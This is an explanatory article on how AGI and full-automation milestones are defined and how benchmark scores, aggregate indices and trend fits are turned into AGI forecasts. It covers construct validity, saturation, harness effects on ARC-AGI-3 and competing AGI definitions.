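# Defining and measuring AGI and automation milestones from AI benchmark scores

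## How a test score becomes a claim about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broadly human-level ability. There are several definitions because people disagree about what "broadly" and "human-level" should mean. A related idea is full automation, the point at which machines could do, or actually do, all of a specified body of work without people. Researchers, AI companies and forecasters try to predict when milestones like these will arrive. Much of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which compare AI models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

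Turning a benchmark score into a claim about when AGI will arrive takes several steps, usually in the following order. Each step is justified only if a particular condition holds.

1. Someone defines the milestone. The definition has to be precise enough that two people examining the same AI system would agree on whether it qualifies.
2. A tester scores models on a benchmark under stated conditions, such as which tools a model gets and how much computing it may use. The conditions have to be similar enough across models that a gap in scores reflects a gap in ability.
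3. An analyst combines the scores from many benchmarks into an aggregate, one number per model. The abilities behind those benchmarks have to rise and fall together closely enough that one number loses little of importance.
4. The analyst plots the aggregate against the models' release dates and fits a trend. A point on the scale has to mean the same thing for the oldest model as for the newest.
5. Someone picks a threshold, the value of the aggregate that is supposed to match the milestone. There has to be outside evidence that models above that value meet the definition and models below it do not.
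6. A forecaster extends the trend to the threshold and reads off a date. Whatever has driven the trend has to go on driving it at the same pace until then.

### What a score is a score of

Humanity's Last Exam is a good example of a benchmark, partly because its name encourages people to read a high score as a sign of AGI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from difficult questions across many academic subjects, and it now has 2,500 questions. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports that the makers settled on that number after getting public feedback and removing questions whose answers could be found with a web search. A model writes an answer to each question, a grader compares it with the official answer, and the score is the percentage right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the exam, used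 another AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the grader.

In that January 2025 paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full exam, at 8%. The o3-mini model scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced two new versions of its strongest models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The results table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

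The test conditions behind those two numbers differ. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 with tools and at the highest effort setting. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids, according to a page of unofficial notes on its test results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If tools helped Fable 5.2 about as much, they would explain roughly an eighth of the 66-point rise since o1. So the two scores are only loosely comparable, but most of the improvement probably didn't come from tools.

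The models certainly got better at answering hard exam questions, but Phan and colleagues themselves cautioned that a high score alone would not suggest AGI. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A mathematics benchmark lacks construct validity if models can score well without being able to do mathematics, for instance by having memorized the answers.

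*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark into four parts to show where validity can be lost: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that people make from the result. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A task can be subtly unrepresentative of the phenomenon. If a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that bans calculators, their numbers will be chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

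Test makers often don't show that a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 that presented benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 53.4% offered any evidence for construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The other benchmarks may still be valid, but anyone who bases a forecast on them has to make the case for their validity.

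### Why scores bunch up at the top

Even a valid benchmark has a limited working life. Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is, using an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores, as fractions, and n for the number of questions:

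SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

saturation index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The index runs from 0 to 1 and nears 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart. If the best model gets 90% on a test of 2,500 questions and the fifth-best gets 88%, SE is about 0.063 and the index is 0.90, which falls in the "very high" band. If the fifth-best model got 80% instead, the index would be about 0.14, which counts as low.

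By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on a judgment call in the formula, the square root of n, which treats 2,500 questions as though they were 50 so that very large tests don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. With the full 2,500 in the example above, the index falls from 0.90 to 0.006, from the top band to the bottom one. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. A benchmark with five models stuck together at 30% would look saturated too, even though the study's own definition calls that stagnation.

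Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid and models converge near its ceiling, they may simply have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when real differences between models remain but the test can no longer measure them. Either way, a trend line based on the benchmark can no longer show improvement.

### The logistic curve and log-odds

Scores therefore make a poor ruler, squashed at both ends. The standard repair is to assume that ability itself can keep growing, and that scores follow from it along an S-shaped logistic curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this form:

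score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%. Each step is the same gain in capability, but the first adds 23 points and the fourth adds only 3. Judged by raw score alone, progress would seem to be slowing to a stop.

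Converting scores to log-odds undoes the compression near 0% and 100%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. On this scale, a ten-point rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41, while one from 89% to 99% is a gain of 2.5. The two Humanity's Last Exam scores, 8% and 74.2%, become −2.44 and 1.06, a difference of 3.5, though some of that difference is due to the tools. A further gain of 3.5 would raise the score to about 99%, an increase of only 25 points.

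The correction is less reliable near the ceiling, where small differences in score become large differences in log-odds. Answer keys contain errors, and if 2% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model will score only about 98% and the formula will count the shortfall as a limit on the model. Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom, since a model that guesses at random still gets about 25% on four-option multiple choice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both effects.

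### Why trackers combine many tests

Because of the S-curve, no single benchmark can track AI progress for long. Epoch AI, the research group that led the work, explains in a plain-language account of it that bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and superb models both score 100%. A test distinguishes models only while their scores are in its middle range, which they pass through quickly. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires easy tests for old models, hard tests for new ones, and a way to link their results.

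Missing results are another reason to use a shared scale. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 entries, so about four out of five were blank, even after they dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models often have no benchmark in common, and then they can be compared only on a shared scale.

Any one test can give an odd picture of a model's ability. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that a benchmark score is an imperfect reading of the ability users care about, such as mathematics, rather than the ability itself. Combining many separate readings should tend to cancel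 the quirks of each, much as measuring a table's length several times is more reliable than measuring it once.

Averaging test scores cancels the tests' errors only if those errors are independent. If every test consists of tidy questions with known answers, averaging forty of them does not reduce that bias. Kearns also found that the standard statistical methods for extracting a common ability from many scores tend to produce a proxy for model size, which is a poor substitute for a measure of what the model can do.

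All this combining produces a single figure. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from a firm that tests models independently, puts Fable 5.2 at 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, against a median of 40 for comparable models. The score is good for ranking models on that firm's scale, but a reader can't tell from it which jobs the model could do.

### From a trend to a date

An analyst can plot an aggregate score against time. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, which also underlies Epoch AI's regularly updated Capabilities Index, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67).

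Trackers describe other quantities by their doubling time, the number of months a quantity takes to double on a fitted exponential trend. Something that grows from 1 to 8 in twelve months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is four months. In general:

doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

Ho and colleagues convert their 0.55 units a year into growth in a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A footnote gives 7.6-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of about four months, but the main text gives about five months. The difference compounds, so over two years the horizon would grow 64-fold with a four-month doubling time and 28-fold with a five-month one.

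The last step needs a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that someone defines AGI as a score of 3.75 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5, among the highest-scoring models when they wrote, stood at 2.65. At 0.55 units a year, the fitted line covers the remaining 1.1 units and reaches the threshold two years after GPT-5. The confidence interval for the slope gives a range of about 20 to 29 months. If someone else sets the threshold at 4.3, the central date moves a year later, which is more than the full width of that range, and the fitted line cannot show which threshold is right.

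## What counts as AGI or full automation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing that day its president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing that it had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Brockman replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived."

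Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026). Nobody can check the two claims as they stand, but Astra can be checked against definitions that other people have written.

### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Economically valuable work includes plumbing and nursing as well as programming, and "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. For illustration, suppose desk work takes up 45% of working hours but earns 55% of wages. A system that outperformed humans at every desk job but could do nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours.

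People also change the definition when they retell it. Fortune (2025) reported it as a system that can perform most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. That version is much easier to meet because it excludes physical work and only requires matching human performance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a far more specific definition. It reports on a regular survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. Under its definition, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Researchers could in principle check every part of this, although it would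 be a huge job. The wording is not fully consistent, because a footnote describes the target as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines two of its milestones by whether an AI company would rather do without human workers than without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Under the definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The group's third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is AI that outperforms top human experts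 at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

A company can pass the first two milestones while its staff are still useful. Say the engineers alone produce 100 units of work, the AI alone produces 120, and the two together produce 200. The company has an Automated Coder, but it would lose 80 units by firing the engineers. So having an Automated Coder doesn't mean that coding is fully automated, in the sense that people have nothing left to add. An outsider would also find it hard to confirm that a company has an Automated Coder, since no company has to choose between its engineers and the AI.

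### Definitions based on levels and tests

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that rates systems on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. An "emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A chess engine, for example, is superhuman but narrow. A separate scale for autonomy runs from a tool under a person's control to an agent acting by itself. Keeping it separate makes sense because people can choose to give a very capable system little freedom.

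*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses one human reference point instead, a well-educated adult, and gives each model a score from 0% to 100%.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, needed a definition of AGI that someone could still apply years later. Its best-known AGI question, from 2020, requires a single system to pass four tests. The system has to convince judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. It also has to average 90% on a broad academic exam, with no subject below 75%, and get 90% of interview-level programming problems right on the first try. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also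 warn that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions, because criteria that a moderator can verify have to be narrow.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, made a bet in 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film, which many people can do, to writing a Pulitzer-caliber book or making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, which almost no one can. Another task is to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

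### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Others were about full automation of labor, which exists when machines could do every occupation without help, at higher quality and lower cost than people. Both sets of questions came with instructions to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

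The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The only substantive difference between the definitions is that the first covers tasks and the second covers occupations. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation made up of those tasks, so full automation of labor shouldn't come later.

The researchers' earlier surveys also found a gap between the two milestones. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labor, a gap of 104 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016 the average respondent put full automation of labor 122 years away, compared with 45 years (2061) for high-level machine intelligence.

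Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible causes:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious.
- People may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task."
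- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

The last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though the question explicitly excluded deployment as a requirement.

The forecasts also depended on the answer format. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

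*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, proposes pooling the two questions and reporting a range. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. This range is less misleading than either median alone, but much of its width comes from an inconsistency that nobody has explained.

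The survey is also outdated in at least one respect. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI's models produced a computer-checked proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in three years. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work.

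Newer surveys still disagree widely. Epoch AI analyzed one in which half the respondents, whom it described as roughly junior AI professionals, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May 2026 used the 90th-percentile definition and found a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The institute asked when more than half of its own panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could happen well after a system qualifies. The dates also assume that this agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. For someone with the median views, an overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the overall 50% date at about 2057.

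### The choices behind a definition

The table compares the definitions on three of the points where they differ. The FRI row is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

| Definition | Human comparison | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans," not specified | Included | Not mentioned |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers, every task | Included | Below human cost |
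| Full automation of labor | Human workers, every occupation | Included | Below human cost |
| FRI | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Up to five times human cost |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Median skilled adult | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Metaculus question | Set scores on four tests | Included | Not mentioned |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | From ordinary viewer to Nobel laureate | Excluded | Not mentioned |
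| Automated Coder | The company's own engineers | Excluded | Part of the company's choice |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Definitions of AGI and full automation can also refer to either ability or deployment. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a capability first exists, companies build it into widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

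Whether a definition is about tasks or jobs matters because errors accumulate. If a job consists of 20 tasks in a row, with no chance to correct mistakes, a system that succeeds at each task 95% of the time completes the whole job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A system that succeeds at each task 99% of the time completes the job 82% of the time. Both systems would seem nearly perfect if only tasks were counted, despite the large difference in how often they complete the job.

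Most of the definitions leave out how reliable the system has to be. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but for only 70 minutes at 80%, so the choice of success rate can change that time about tenfold.

The remaining choice is whether one system has to do everything. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the September claims. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found the proof, while Astra put it into computer-checkable form and verified it. Finding the proof therefore counts if the definition covers all of a company's systems together, but not if the question is whether Astra alone is AGI.

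### AGI in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

For almost seven years, the term also had a legal function. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this history through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

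The charter's wording was too vague for that purpose. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year used a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This test can be checked against financial accounts, but it doesn't measure general ability. A narrow system that designs drugs might earn $100 billion, while a fully general one might earn little if competitors sold something just as good.

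Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune says Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Under an agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

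Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause, as does Quartz (2026), which says Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before determining its obligations.

If the terms of the October 2025 agreement had still been in force a year later, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have required a panel to examine the evidence. By September 2026, Brockman could talk about an AGI era without triggering such a review. He may still be right about Astra, but his remark is weaker evidence than a formal declaration would have been.

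### Checking Astra against the definitions

The AGI Society collected Astra's published results, most of them from OpenAI. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating workflows). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Astra isn't equally good at everything.

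**OpenAI's charter.** The most relevant evidence would be Astra's score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, but the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that the company didn't report one. Astra's low AutomationBench score is a reason to doubt that it meets the charter's definition. Even a perfect GDPval score wouldn't show whether Astra can do physical work, which the charter doesn't exclude.

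**DeepMind's levels** require a comparison with people, and a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test doesn't show how many skilled adults would have scored lower. ARC-AGI-3 does include a comparison, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the benchmark's levels. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, treats the number of actions as a measure of how much experience a system needs to learn. So Astra is probably at least "competent" at learning puzzles of this kind. The foundation cautions that even a saturated ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI.

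**The Metaculus question.** Astra would need to handle physical objects to build the model car, and none of the scores above involves doing so.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks. His comments appear in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread. He has a stake in the bet, and the Navier–Stokes result followed within days. Turning that proof into checkable form is clearly relevant to the proof-translation task, but the task covers "arbitrary proofs," not just one. Finding the proof might count as a Nobel-caliber discovery, but the other model found it. Even with generous marking, Astra is far from completing eight of the ten tasks.

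**The AI Futures milestones.** In August, Lifland and his coauthors were still forecasting the Automated Coder, and in November they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so they evidently didn't think Astra had reached either milestone.

**The two survey definitions.** These cover every task or every occupation, including surgery and wiring a house. Astra clearly doesn't meet them.

Newer models score higher than Astra on some of the same tests, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam by 17 points but scored well under 50% on the Remote Labor Index.

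Astra was not the strongest model overall when it came out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If broad ability makes a model AGI, and Astra has enough of it, then at least two other models had already qualified.

### Whether human-level AI has arrived

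The best argument that AGI is already here comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and doesn't depend on Astra. He argues that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in 2023, pointing out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He now tells Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language" in the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

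The term's history gives him some support. According to Huxiu, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper that few people noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to cofound DeepMind, independently suggested it as a book title to describe machines with general abilities. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, tells Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point."

Agüera y Arcas's argument works if AGI means only generality. But by that definition, AGI arrived years ago without replacing most workers, so its arrival doesn't help much in predicting when full automation will come.

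*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar case and accuses critics of changing the criteria for AGI. It also says that several of the Marcus–Brundage tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the Nobel and Pulitzer tasks, since almost no human could pass them. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he gave no criteria. Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions."

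Other researchers think today's systems lack something essential. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. Goertzel has used Astra and says that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how a system learns, so no score on a test of finished work could resolve it, though an employer deciding whether to automate a job might not care how much the system had read.

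Independent researchers and benchmark creators warn that Astra's record benchmark scores rely on heavy prompt optimization rather than general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Huxiu argues that a real AGI would leave nothing to argue about, so the dispute itself proves AGI hasn't arrived. This argument is weaker because people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about the same machine, however capable it becomes.

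Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark more charitably, as a claim about history, like saying that the smartphone era began with a phone that lacked most of today's features. Bauschard himself calls Astra "proto-AGI." Read as a claim about history, Brockman's remark may turn out to be right, but nobody can use it as a data point today because it is in effect a prediction about how people will later describe 2026.

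### Whether to keep the term

Some people would rather not use the term AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April put less emphasis on AGI than the company's 2018 charter did. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) calls AGI "a term of hype," but it proposes a new version of the Turing test rather than a new term.

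A more substantial argument is that "AGI" may not refer to any single moment. Google DeepMind researchers including Legg treat machine intelligence as a continuum in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026). They think society might experience a series of transformative changes instead of one big step when human-level AI appears.

AGI may also be the wrong threshold for safety policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology long before it is general. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore trigger extra precautions when a model shows specific dangerous capabilities, whether or not it counts as AGI.

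Dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people who share a definition, work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing. A name for broadly human-level ability is still useful, as long as its users say which version they mean.

Forecasts show why that condition matters. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027." Benaich normally grades the predictions a year later, and he judged two of last year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade the AGI prediction, because the report doesn't define AGI. The prediction was already true when Benaich published it under the definition Agüera y Arcas uses, and it will almost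 certainly be false under the survey definition of full automation of labor.

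## What a single benchmark score depends on

People usually quote a benchmark score as though it belonged to the model alone, but the model's ability is only one of the things that produce it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the dependence as an equation, which simplifies to:

score = f(ability; test version, harness, budget, grader) + chance error

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and turns during a test. The inference budget is the computing, tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), attempts or money the model may use on a task. The grader is a program, a person or another AI model that marks the answers. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. Someone who fits a trend line to the scores will then mistake the change in score for progress.

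### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest recent case. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a collection of small video games, each on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. On each turn the player presses a key or clicks a cell, and the grid changes. The games contain no words or numbers. Without instructions, the player has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal by experiment, then win a series of increasingly hard levels. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

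The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and a cap limits the extra credit for beating it. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%.

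OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what most people would get.

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes it writes in its replies, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest part of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is enough for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells, while one level of a public game takes people about 50 moves.

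The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. OpenAI had already tried both changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways itself, on 55 games that it keeps private:

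| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness with reasoning effort set to maximum.

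The standard score of 62.7% shows how Astra performs under the same conditions as its rivals, when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score of 99.9% shows how Astra performs with memory features that OpenAI built for it and uses in its own products. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter score is probably more relevant for judging what work a company could automate with Astra, while the standard score is safer for comparing models from different companies.

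Many outlets immediately made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did this too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large increase, but about 37 of the 92 points in the popular comparison came from changing the test conditions.

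The harness also affects the measured gap between rival models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from 4 December in which OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard harness. With adapters, they scored 100% and 97.5%, which narrowed the gap from 20.5 percentage points to 2.5. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

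Harnesses can also contain a lot of human problem-solving. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. A result like 97.1% partly measures how well the researchers' strategy happened to suit the game. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it relies on general features that any developer can use.

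ARC Prize cautions that saturating the test wouldn't prove AGI, and this applies to both of Astra's scores. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and real work often has none of these.

### Correcting for guesses and faulty questions

Some distortions are regular enough to correct with arithmetic, including the boost that guessing gives to multiple-choice scores. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives:

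corrected score = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With four options, g is 0.25, so a score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. A score of 25% becomes zero. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results this way before combining them with others.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If a model knows 40% of the answers and can narrow the other questions down to two options, it will also score 70% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5). The correction gives it 60%, which is too high if the aim is to measure how many answers it knows.

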